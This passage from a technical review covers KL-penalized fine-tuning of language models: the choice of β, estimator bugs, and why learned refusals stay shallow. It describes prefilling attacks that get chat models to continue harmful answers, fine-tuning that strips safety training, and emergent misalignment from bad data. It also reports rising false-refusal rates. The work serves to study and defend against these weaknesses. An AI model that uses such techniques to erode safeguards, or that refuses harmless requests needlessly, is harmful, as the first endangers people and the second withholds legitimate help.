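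Huang, Wu and colleagues tested whether a larger penalty prevents this kind of failure in a full-sized model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They also used the checkpoint as the reference model, because penalizing distance from the original base model had quickly worsened performance.

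Without a penalty, accuracy on AIME began to fall immediately. With a penalty coefficient β between 0.001 and 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. The sweep included no values between 0.1 and 1, so a useful setting could lie there.

The team then measured the divergence in both directions after 100 steps. Larger penalties sharply reduced KL(tuned ‖ reference), which the penalty targets, but reduced KL(reference ‖ tuned) much less. A model that abandons some of its methods produces this pattern. For example, if the reference model uses two methods equally often and the tuned model uses one of them 99.9% of the time, KL(tuned ‖ reference) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(reference ‖ tuned) is 2.8 nats.

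They conclude that the model had collapsed onto shortcuts that earn reward on the training problems but fail on new ones. The divergences are consistent with this account but don't show which shortcuts the model learned. Their proposed remedy, adding one correct response from the reference model to every group, provides a better test. It stabilized training where the penalty hadn't, as one would expect if the problem was that the model had lost methods.

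*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports a similar decline in other models. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose and then dropped abruptly under three versions of penalty-free training and under GRPO with a KL penalty. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO reached 43.3% with or without the penalty. A method that suggested four different strategies for each problem and kept any one of them from growing faster than the others reached 56.7%. Giving GRPO only the suggestions did not improve its accuracy on that test.

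They also prove that no fixed penalty can always prevent collapse, because one strategy takes over once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β. The proof treats each strategy as a single choice with one reward. The tilted distribution over whole responses favors the better strategy less strongly. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, even a very small β multiplies the odds of the first over the second by only 9/8, since correct responses from both earn the same reward. A near-total collapse onto one of two such strategies would therefore have to come from the training process.

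### When the code applies a different penalty

Shah and colleagues examined two common ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. K1 is ln(tuned probability/reference probability) for each sampled token. K3 is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference probability divided by the tuned probability. Both equal the KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

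A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct update. In the original poem example, the reference model flatters 20% of the time. Suppose that the current model flatters 90% of the time, and treat each response as a single token:

| Estimate | Flattery | Criticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 1.50 | −2.08 | 1.15 |
| K3 | 0.73 | 4.92 | 1.15 |

Many programs subtract β times the KL estimate from each response's reward. Subtracting K1 lowers the reward for flattery and raises it for criticism, which pulls the model back toward the reference. K3 lowers the reward for criticism far more than for flattery, so the penalty pushes the model further from the reference.

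Other programs add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly, which ignores that changing the model also changes which responses it samples. With K1, the gradient averages exactly zero, so β = 1 has the same average effect as β = 0 but adds noise. With K3, the gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ tuned) at each token. In the example, this pulls the model toward the reference about twice as hard as the intended penalty would. GRPO commonly uses K3 in the loss this way.

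Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Training with K1 in the loss was often unstable, and when it was stable it performed much like training without a penalty. K1 in the reward, the only one of the four configurations with the correct gradient, did best. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. Llama gained more on mathematics than on college science.

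Faulty gradients probably don't explain the declines in *ARMOR*. Its main experiments put K3 in the loss, but repeating them with a squared estimate, whose gradient is correct, gave the same results.

Some programs also cap the log ratios to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that capping changes the objective in a way that more data can't correct. With a cap of 5, a response that has become 10,000 times as likely would count as 5 instead of 9.2, so the cap would weaken the penalty most for the most extreme changes.

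### Measured variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalized better to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning did, but produced less varied output. *SuperHF* (2023), which replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised fine-tuning, reports an extreme loss of variety. With β = 0, one model gave nearly the same reply to almost every adversarial question. When asked about ice cream machines, for example, it replied that the content violated community standards.

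For checkable tasks, researchers often measure variety by Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Li and colleagues compared penalties in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and database queries. Training with the usual penalty or with none raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered Pass@k. On unfamiliar tasks, the usual penalty did even worse than no penalty. It also led the model to a single style of solution, whereas penalizing KL(reference ‖ tuned) preserved several.

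The alternative method, which improved both measures over GRPO, works like rehearsal. Before training, it stores the reference model's correct responses to problems that model has already mastered. During training, the penalty grows when those responses become unlikely. Difficult problems carry no penalty, so the model can explore freely on them. The method changes both the direction of the divergence and the prompts to which the penalty applies, and either change could account for part of the gain.

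Putting K3 in the loss also targets KL(reference ‖ tuned), but it didn't prevent the decline in *ARMOR*. One likely reason is that K3 compares next-token probabilities only along responses that the tuned model still writes. Once the model stops using a method, the method's later steps no longer appear in its responses, though they remain in stored ones.

Most of these comparisons compare one penalty with another or with no penalty. Outside Dymetman's tiny model, they show little about how variety changes with β, so a published value of β is hard to interpret.

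### What a published β reveals

The regularization coefficient β has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients as high as 500 because its reward, a negative squared error, took very large values. GRPO changes the scale from prompt to prompt by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and about 0.1 when 1% are, so the same published β is effectively five times smaller on the harder prompt.

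The reference model matters just as much. Dymetman calculates the β at which the tilted distribution is correct 90% of the time, for rewards of 0 and 1 without GRPO's rescaling. This β is 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. If the reference model is already correct 90% of the time, every finite β raises accuracy above that level.

Training can even reverse the predicted direction of an effect. For the tilted distribution, lowering β never lowers the average proxy reward. But in a sweep of ordinary reinforcement learning in *SuperHF* (2023), lowering β from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from −2.13 to −1.85, while removing the penalty lowered it to −2.86. The weakest penalties made training unstable. The other settings were fixed at those of the best earlier run, so the runs with weak penalties might have done better if tuned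 separately.

Within one recipe, if everything else is unchanged and the penalty is correctly implemented, a larger β should lower KL(tuned ‖ reference). Between recipes, readers can conclude almost nothing from β alone about which dispositions survived. The divergence measured in both directions and the prompts used to measure it would be more informative. Outcomes differ even without a penalty (β = 0), where training left earlier abilities nearly intact in *RL's Razor* but led to a rapid decline in *ARMOR*.

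## Why learned refusals and rule-following are brittle

A single divergence figure for a whole response also doesn't show where the tuned model departs from the reference. In refusals, most of the divergence tends to be in the first few words. A chat model that declines a harmful request nearly always opens with an apology or a statement that it can't help. If a response begins some other way, the model often continues much as it would have before safety training. The tilted distribution predicts part of this brittleness, and the limits of training data explain more of it.

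### The ideal model after a compliant opening

Split a response into an opening s and a continuation c. Among responses that begin with s, the tilted distribution gives each continuation the probability

tilted(c given s) = reference(c given s) × exp(r(s, c)/β) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the normalizing sum over all continuations of s. If all of them get the same reward, the exponential cancels and the tuned model has the same distribution over continuations as the reference model, whatever β is. For example, a reward model might give the same low score to every response that starts to comply with a harmful request, even one that later stops and declines. Tuning then makes such openings rare without changing how the model continues after them.

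If the reward model instead gives higher scores to responses that return to refusal after a compliant opening, tuning multiplies the odds of returning by exp(reward gap/β), just as it does for refusing at the start. But the starting odds of returning are much lower, because hardly any text begins to comply and then declines. Suppose the reference model refuses at the start 5% of the time and returns to refusal after a compliant opening once in 10,000 times, and that refusing scores 1 higher than complying in both cases.

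| β | Refuses at the start | Returns to refusal after a compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 69% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

(The middle column compares refusing with complying throughout. Counting late returns as a third option would lower 99.9% to 99.7%.)

When β is below about 0.34, the ideal model is more likely than not to refuse a harmful request at the start of its reply. β must be below about 0.11 for it to be more likely than not to return to refusing after it has begun to comply. Between those values, the model refuses most harmful requests but usually keeps going once it has begun to comply. An evaluation that only sends requests and classifies the replies would not detect this.

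### Why actual training should do worse

According to the table, a small enough β makes refusals both frequent and deep. On-policy training is unlikely to achieve this, because the model learns only from responses it produces. In the example, about one in 10,500 of the reference model's responses starts to comply and then declines. Once the model has learned to refuse at the start 99.9% of the time, with its later behavior unchanged, this falls to one in ten million. As the model gets better at refusing at the start, it therefore has fewer chances to learn how to recover from a bad opening.

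Learning to recover from a bad opening also adds little to the objective. At β = 0.1, a model with the best possible openings that never learns to recover scores only 0.0002 below the maximum. The KL penalty doesn't prevent the model from learning to recover, since changes to responses it almost never gives add almost nothing to the divergence.

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) derives a general version of this argument. The training signal at each position depends on how much the token chosen there still affects the expected harm of the whole response. In the example, the opening accounts for 500 times as much of the variance in harm as the later choice. If the opening settles the outcome completely, later positions receive no signal, and Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep refusals "regardless of optimization quality". That seems too strong for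 cases where the model can still recover. In the example, a small signal remains, and the ideal model at β = 0.05 almost always recovers.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't rely on the model's own samples, so their shallowness needs another explanation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) offers the simplest one. People who write training examples have no natural reason to show the assistant starting to help with something harmful and then declining.

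Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a model learns little from a token to which it already assigns high probability. They measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each successive token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses. In both, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then settled at a much higher level. Their proof that later tokens contribute almost nothing to learning assumes probabilities close to 1, but they treat values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, training still pushes on a token's score about half as strongly as it does for a token with probability near 0, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the pattern.

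Qi, Qiu and colleagues find in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies in the early tokens, so refusals may not be a special case.

### Measuring divergence by position

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model, then measured the divergence between the next-token distributions of each chat model and its base at every token of the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pattern, with later positions barely changed from the base model.

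These curves can't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. They compare each chat model with its base model, so they include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, while the continuation argument concerns distance from the reference model. They are also measured on answers that the chat model would almost never write. Those answers are suitable for studying what happens after a compliant opening, but using them means the curves don't measure the divergence that training penalizes.

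A more telling test used only the base models, which gave harmful answers to 69% (Llama) and 85% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers made every response begin with "I cannot", the rates fell to 16% and 9%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2% and 1%. The base models could already finish a refusal, so safety training only had to supply the start. The chat models seem to depend on such starts, since each opened at least 96% of its responses to these instructions with one or two stock phrases.

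The dependence also works in the other direction. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refused almost all of these requests. When its response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases. With the first 40 tokens, this rose to 57%.

### Two remedies

The more direct remedy is to train on the situations that ordinary training misses. Qi and colleagues took 256 other harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, to keep the rest of its behavior the same.

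After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 3% of cases after five tokens and 4.5% after 40. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. The success rates of two other kinds of attack, which the new examples did not imitate, fell from 37% to 18% and from 55% to 11%. The model's win rate on a general benchmark dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Young analyzes a similar remedy that directly rewards recovery after a compliant opening. Where the opening has already determined the harm, the best model's log odds of recovery rise by a fixed amount, as under the ratio rule. Recovery therefore remains hardest to teach where the reference model almost never recovers.

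The other remedy protects existing refusals during further fine-tuning, which can easily remove them. Qi and colleagues used the chat model as the reference and gave each token position its own β. The usual supervised push toward a training token is multiplied by

2 / (1 + ratio^β)

where the ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the chat model. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. For a token that has become ten times as likely, it is 0.02 at β = 2 and 0.89 at β = 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, then compared this schedule with the same β at every position. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and, separately, on grade-school mathematics problems.

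| Penalty | Harmful answers, after harmful examples | Mathematics accuracy, after mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| No penalty | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |

A large β on every token preserved refusals but ruined the mathematics training. Concentrating the penalty on five tokens gave most of the protection with much less harm to that training, which is good evidence that refusal depends mostly on these tokens. However, the schedule does not deepen refusals. It also required the learning rate to increase gradually over the first ten steps, because the factor is 1 at first and early steps can do damage before the penalty takes effect. Without that gradual increase, the harmful rate under the same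 schedule was 29%.

### Models whose change is spread out

Some newer methods change much more than the opening words. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a system prompt to instruct the model to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. They train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with GRPO at β = 0.001 on conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. One version of the reward checks only that the decision is correct and that a reply follows it.

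When both were given this prompt, the trained and untrained models diverged throughout the assessment, with the divergence peaking near the decision and then fading. With the reward for correct decisions, average safety on five tests of multi-turn attacks rose from 60% to 90% for Llama and from 46% to 93% for Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful also rose, from 10% to 20% for Llama and from 7% to 26% for Qwen.

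Ma and colleagues then tested how deep the protection went. Fixing the decision at "refuse" made even the untrained models perfectly safe; a refusal opening had nearly done the same for the base models in 2024. When the reply nevertheless began with part of a harmful answer, training helped Llama considerably but Qwen only slightly, and protection declined with depth in every model. But training did more than move the fragile point, since the trained models gave far safer replies than the untrained ones even when the team fixed the decision at "comply".

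In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that reason at length before answering, using separate rewards for recognizing harmful intent in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful alternatives. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93, compared with 79 for GRPO with a single safe-or-unsafe reward. Its false refusals also rose, from about 5% to 48%. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced them to 22% but lowered the safety score by about three points.

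Neither study shows that these gains come from changes beyond the opening words, because rewards, data and response format changed at the same time. Young also points out that all positions share the same network weights, so training the opening can shift later token probabilities without making recovery from a harmful start any more likely. Divergence at later positions therefore isn't evidence of deeper safety by itself, and recovery has to be measured separately. The 2024 recovery examples are still the most convincing case, since both the later divergence and the recovery rate rose after one fairly simple change to the training data.

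### A sweep of β on refusals

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, varied β in reinforcement learning and measured refusals directly. Their reward is the model's own confidence, the negative of its average uncertainty about the next token. Chat models with safety training tend to be more confident when they refuse than when they produce harmful text, so this reward favors refusal without any labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted 84.3% of attacks before training, averaged over 20 methods. The results afterwards were:

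| β | Attacks resisted | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 3.0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 4.1 |

A smaller β made refusals more robust here, whereas a larger β did so in the fine-tuning experiment of Qi and colleagues. Both results agree with the theory, because the confidence reward here favored refusal and the harmful examples in the fine-tuning experiment opposed it. A strong penalty keeps refusals at the reference model's rate, so it protects them only if the rest of the training would lower that rate.

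The size of the effect fits the prediction less well. With a fixed reward, dividing β by 100 should make the change in log odds 100 times as large, but here it only made the change four times as large. Some mismatch is inevitable because the rates average over many prompts and the reward changes as the model grows more confident. Even so, the runs at small β probably ended far from the ideal model, as in much other reinforcement learning.

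At the smallest β, scores also fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a programming one, which Shen and colleagues attribute to overfitting to refusals. They don't report how often the model recovers after a compliant opening, so their sweep can't test the gap between the two columns of the invented example.

### Rules that apply to every word

A ban on a certain word differs from a refusal because the opening can't guarantee that the rest of the response will comply. Suppose that the reference model uses the word once every 500 tokens, and that a 300-token response gets 1 more unit of reward if the word never appears. The reference model follows the rule in 55% of responses. At β = 0.1, the ideal model breaks it in only about four responses in 100,000. It achieves this by cutting the word's probability by a factor of about 12,000 at the first token and 22,000 at the last.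 On-policy training should learn this more easily than late refusal, because the model keeps producing partial responses that have followed the rule so far.

Rule-following is more brittle in longer responses because the divergence required to obey throughout grows with length, from 0.6 nats for 300 tokens to 6 nats for 3,000, while the reward for obeying stays at 1. At β = 0.1, the ideal model would break the rule in half of its responses of about 5,000 tokens.

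Once a model has used a banned word, its later behavior depends on how the reward counts violations. If a single use reduces the reward to zero, every continuation after it gets the same reward, so the ideal model goes back to using the word as often as the reference model does. Refusals are brittle in the same way. If the reward instead drops by one unit with each use, tuning divides the word's odds by exp(1/β) at every token, including those after the first violation.

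A required format, such as a numbered list or an answer in French, lies somewhere in between. Language models tend to continue in whatever form a response has begun, so the opening largely determines the format of the rest, whether right or wrong. Training has to change later tokens mainly where the reference model would normally leave the format, for example by adding a closing remark after the last item of a list.

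### Rules in a system prompt

A system prompt contains standing instructions that precede a conversation. In the tilted distribution, it is part of the prompt, and each prompt has its own optimum. If the reward doesn't depend on whether a response follows a rule in the system prompt, then at any β the model should follow the rule as often as the reference model does. If following the rule raises the reward, a smaller β should improve compliance.

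Rule-following is at risk when the reward conflicts with the rule. Suppose a system prompt asks for one-sentence answers, the reference model complies 90% of the time, and longer answers receive 0.3 more reward because labelers generally like detail. Preference tuning then lowers compliance to 87% at β = 1 and to 31% at β = 0.1. Strong regularization would preserve the rule here if supervised fine-tuning had taught the reference model to follow it.

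None of this covers system prompts that training never included. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that, by Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence in the training context limits how much the rate of unsafe answers can change there, but not in plain chat, where the penalty never measured divergence. By the same reasoning, a small divergence under one system prompt doesn't guarantee that behavior under another has stayed the same.

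There is much less evidence on rule-following than on refusals. Ma and colleagues trained two models that could already follow the format in the system prompt, and the training rewarded them for using it. The models' scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check for compliance, changed by less than three points in either direction. But those tests left out the system prompt, and the team used only one value of β.

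None of the experiments described here varied β while measuring whether models obeyed word bans, format requirements or system prompts, so the predictions for such rules rest on the formula. A simple test would be to ban a word, train with the same reward at several values of β, and measure how often the model uses the word at all and how often it repeats it after the first use.

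## What further fine-tuning preserves and what it brings back

Preference tuning makes unwanted behavior rare but, at least in the ideal model, doesn't erase it. At any positive β, the tilted distribution leaves some probability on every response the reference model could give, because exp(reward/β) is never zero. In the poem example with candid, flattering and hostile replies, tuning at β = 0.1 leaves about one hostile reply in 65,000. Later training can make such replies common again.

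### How much opposing reward undoes an update

Suppose that a first stage of tuning with coefficient β₁ favors one response over another by a reward gap of g₁. A later stage takes the resulting model as its reference and favors the other response by g₂, with coefficient β₂. The log odds rise by g₁/β₁ and then fall by g₂/β₂, so the later stage exactly cancels the earlier one when

g₂ = g₁ × β₂/β₁

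In the poem example, candor earns 1 more reward than hostility. Tuning at β = 0.1 raises the odds of candor over hostility from 2 to 1 to about 44,000 to 1. A later stage at the same β restores the original odds if its reward favors hostility by 1. If the later stage uses β = 1, the gap must be 10. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 is enough, and a gap that small could easily be an error in the reward model.

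How quickly a real run brings back hostile replies depends on the training method. On-policy reinforcement learning can't reward a hostile reply until the model samples one. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the reply directly and pushes up the least likely tokens most strongly. Making a behavior rare therefore protects much better against later reinforcement learning than against later supervised fine-tuning.

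A few examples can be enough to reverse the tuning if the model treats them as evidence about which character it should play. Suppose a hostile character insults the user in half of its replies and a candid one in one reply out of 1,000. Each independent example of an insult multiplies the odds of the hostile character by 500, or adds 6.2 nats, so two examples more than cancel the 10 nats from tuning. Real networks don't update this neatly, but *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety.

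### Elasticity, resistance and rebound

The Bayesian account predicts only that suppressed behavior can return. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, that it tends to return. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that models tend to keep the distribution they learned in pretraining (resistance) and return to it quickly when later training disturbs them (rebound).

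Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits, so training for prediction is equivalent to training for compression. A model of limited size compresses several datasets best overall by prioritizing the largest. Their theorem concerns a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset, and an even smaller dataset that disturbs the model. As the disturbance grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where k is how many times larger the pretraining dataset is. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

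To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and saved each model after every third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) and 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229).

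Ji and colleagues ran the rebound experiments on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B. They first trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers to users, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples of the same kind. Models with more positive training started out better but declined faster and ended up worse than models with less. The decline was steep at first, then leveled off.

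The initial drop was also steeper in the larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The pattern for film reviews persisted when the team used DPO for the reversal, trained on negative examples first, or used a 72-billion-parameter model.

### Problems with the compression argument

The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets at once, each weighted by its size. Actual training is sequential, and recent data have far more influence than their size suggests. Ten thousand examples of 200 tokens each contain two million tokens, less than a millionth of the three trillion on which TinyLlama was trained. If only size mattered, those examples would hardly have changed the model in the first place, and a few hundred negative examples could not have changed it back. (The comparison is a little unfair, since only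 a small part of the pretraining data resembles a conversation with a chatbot.)

Ji and colleagues also seem to have made a sign error. They define their normalized compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate means better compression, but they interpret a higher rate as worse. By their definition, the theorem implies that the disturbance makes the alignment data easier to compress, which is the opposite of forgetting. This implication is plausible for unrelated datasets, because extra data make a model dominated by pretraining text slightly less specialized.

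The resistance experiment has a different weakness. The loss on another model's responses depends on how random those responses are, as well as on the distance between the two models. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable text, training a later checkpoint on their responses will produce a lower loss than the reverse, even if the distance is the same in both directions.

The rebound results are harder to dismiss, but they don't clearly show a return to pretraining. The negative examples directly opposed the positive ones, whereas the theorem describes a disturbance from unrelated data. Larger models may also decline faster because they learn more from each example. And if every model were returning to the same pretrained behavior, the models with more positive training should have fallen toward the others, not below them.

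### Narrow outputs as another explanation

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the amount of pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the scores of tokens in the training examples and lowers the scores of tokens the model currently predicts, in proportion to their probabilities. If the model's aligned responses all begin the same way, the whole reduction applies to that one opening.

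In the simplest version of their theory, training on one token doesn't affect the scores of similar tokens. Let P be the probability that a response is aligned, a(i) the probability of token i among aligned responses, and b(i) its probability among the others. The rebound force is then

−P × Σ a(i)² + (1 − P) × Σ b(i)²

The sums of squares measure how narrow each set of responses is. The training data add a driving force, Σ [a(i) − b(i)] × p(i), where p(i) is the probability of token i in those data. The change in P is proportional to P(1 − P) times the sum of the two forces.

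Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same first word, and its other responses begin with one of ten equally likely words. The rebound force is −0.89, but it would be −0.08 if the refusals also had ten equally likely first words. Fine-tuning on data that favor neither kind of opening would therefore erode the refusals that share a first word about eleven times as fast.

This could explain why the models with more positive training fell below the others, since a model with narrower aligned responses keeps losing them faster even after its score has dropped to the others' level. It also suggests a risk of weak regularization, since a small β can make refusals more frequent but concentrate them on a few high-reward phrases, which would make them easier to remove later. To test this, one could tune models to the same refusal rate at different values of β and count how many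 training examples it takes to reverse the refusals in each.

Huang and colleagues also find that alignment has a lasting effect. After later training weakened a behavior, new examples of that behavior restored it faster than the original training had established it. They observed this for safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after training on a narrow task. A pull toward pretraining alone would not predict faster relearning.

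However, differences in response length between datasets can make such reversals look faster than they are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that these differences explained most of why a few aligned examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

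Bach and colleagues provide a better test of elasticity, because their training data did not oppose the models' safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before training, they calculated each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the model's weights. They compared a random selection with the 20% of examples with the largest gradients and the 20% closest to the median.

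| Training examples | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: KL from pretrained model | Llama: successful attacks | Llama: KL from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | not given | 3.2% | not given |
| Median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 9.8% | 0.55 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 15.1% | 0.51 |

The examples that damaged safety most also left the model closest to the pretrained one, which Bach and colleagues reasonably call "consistent with" elasticity. They also left it furthest from the aligned model, and *RL's Razor* had already found that divergence on a new task predicted forgetting. Many of the large-gradient examples required short answers where the chat model would normally write long ones. Training on them could, for separate reasons, make the model's style more like the pretrained model's and weaken its safety.

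The team also checked whether these gradients pointed from the aligned model's weights back toward the pretrained model's. They found modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers. This 2026 work on continual safety tuning confirms that harmless data can erode safety and that the model can become more like its pretrained version as this happens. The team didn't vary the size of the pretraining dataset, so the work doesn't confirm that size causes the change.

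### When the tuned model becomes the reference

Engineers who add another stage of KL-regularized training can keep the old reference model or replace it with the preference-tuned one. In the earlier example, a supervised model refuses 5% of harmful requests, and preference tuning at β = 0.1 raises this to 99.9%. Suppose the next stage rewards only helpfulness and scores any answer 0.3 higher than a refusal. At β = 0.1, the ideal model still refuses about 98% of harmful requests if the preference-tuned model is the new reference. If the supervised model remains the reference, the ideal refusal rate is 0.3%, even though training starts from the same preference-tuned weights.

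Faults get the same protection as refusals. Suppose the preference-tuned model also refuses 20% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. With that model as the reference, the next stage has these optima:

| β in the next stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 99.9% | 20% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 0.001% |

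Strong regularization keeps the needless refusals along with the useful ones. At β = 0.1, most of the needless refusals disappear and the useful ones survive, but only because they started with much higher odds. A needless refusal that the reference model gave 99.9% of the time would survive just as well. At β = 0.03, the new reward exactly cancels preference tuning, as the formula for g₂ predicts, and refusals of harmful requests return to 5%.

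### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Keeping a model close to a safe reference can also limit what it learns from bad data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added a KL penalty toward the original chat model to the usual supervised loss. The penalty's weight plays the role of β, with the supervised loss in place of a reward.

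A language model then judged answers to 24 general questions and to 30 questions from the domain of the training data. The table averages the results over the four datasets, with one run per setting.

| KL weight | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
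| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success because it means the model learned its narrow task, even though the task here is undesirable. A penalty weight of 0.1 nearly eliminated broad misalignment and about halved what the model learned in the training domain. Larger weights prevented almost all learning. The penalty compares the two models only on the training texts, so it can affect answers to general questions only indirectly, through the parameters that all responses share.

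At a weight of 0.1, the penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied widely. One task was to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions of this task, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. But on questions about Faroese texts, which the original model never answered correctly, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (41.6%).

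The penalized objective alone does not explain the failure in arithmetic. If the reference model gives a required token a probability of one in a million, and the loss and the penalty count each token equally, the optimum with a penalty weight of 0.1 gives that token a probability of about 69%. An answer with five such tokens would be correct about 16% of the time. A score near zero suggests that training also stopped well short of the optimum.

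The penalty had a more gradual effect in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. It reached 88% at β = 0.1 and 78% at β = 0.3, but at β = 1 it was 61%, below the starting point.

The preferred method mixes ordinary instruction data into the training set. It selects examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals. With 5% extra data, general misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.0%, compared with 1.6% under the KL penalty, and the model learned its narrow task fully. But about 13% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 1% under the KL penalty. In a 32-billion-parameter model, general misalignment was lower with the KL penalty (2.8%) than with the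 added data (4.5%), but the penalty again reduced learning in the training domain by more than half.

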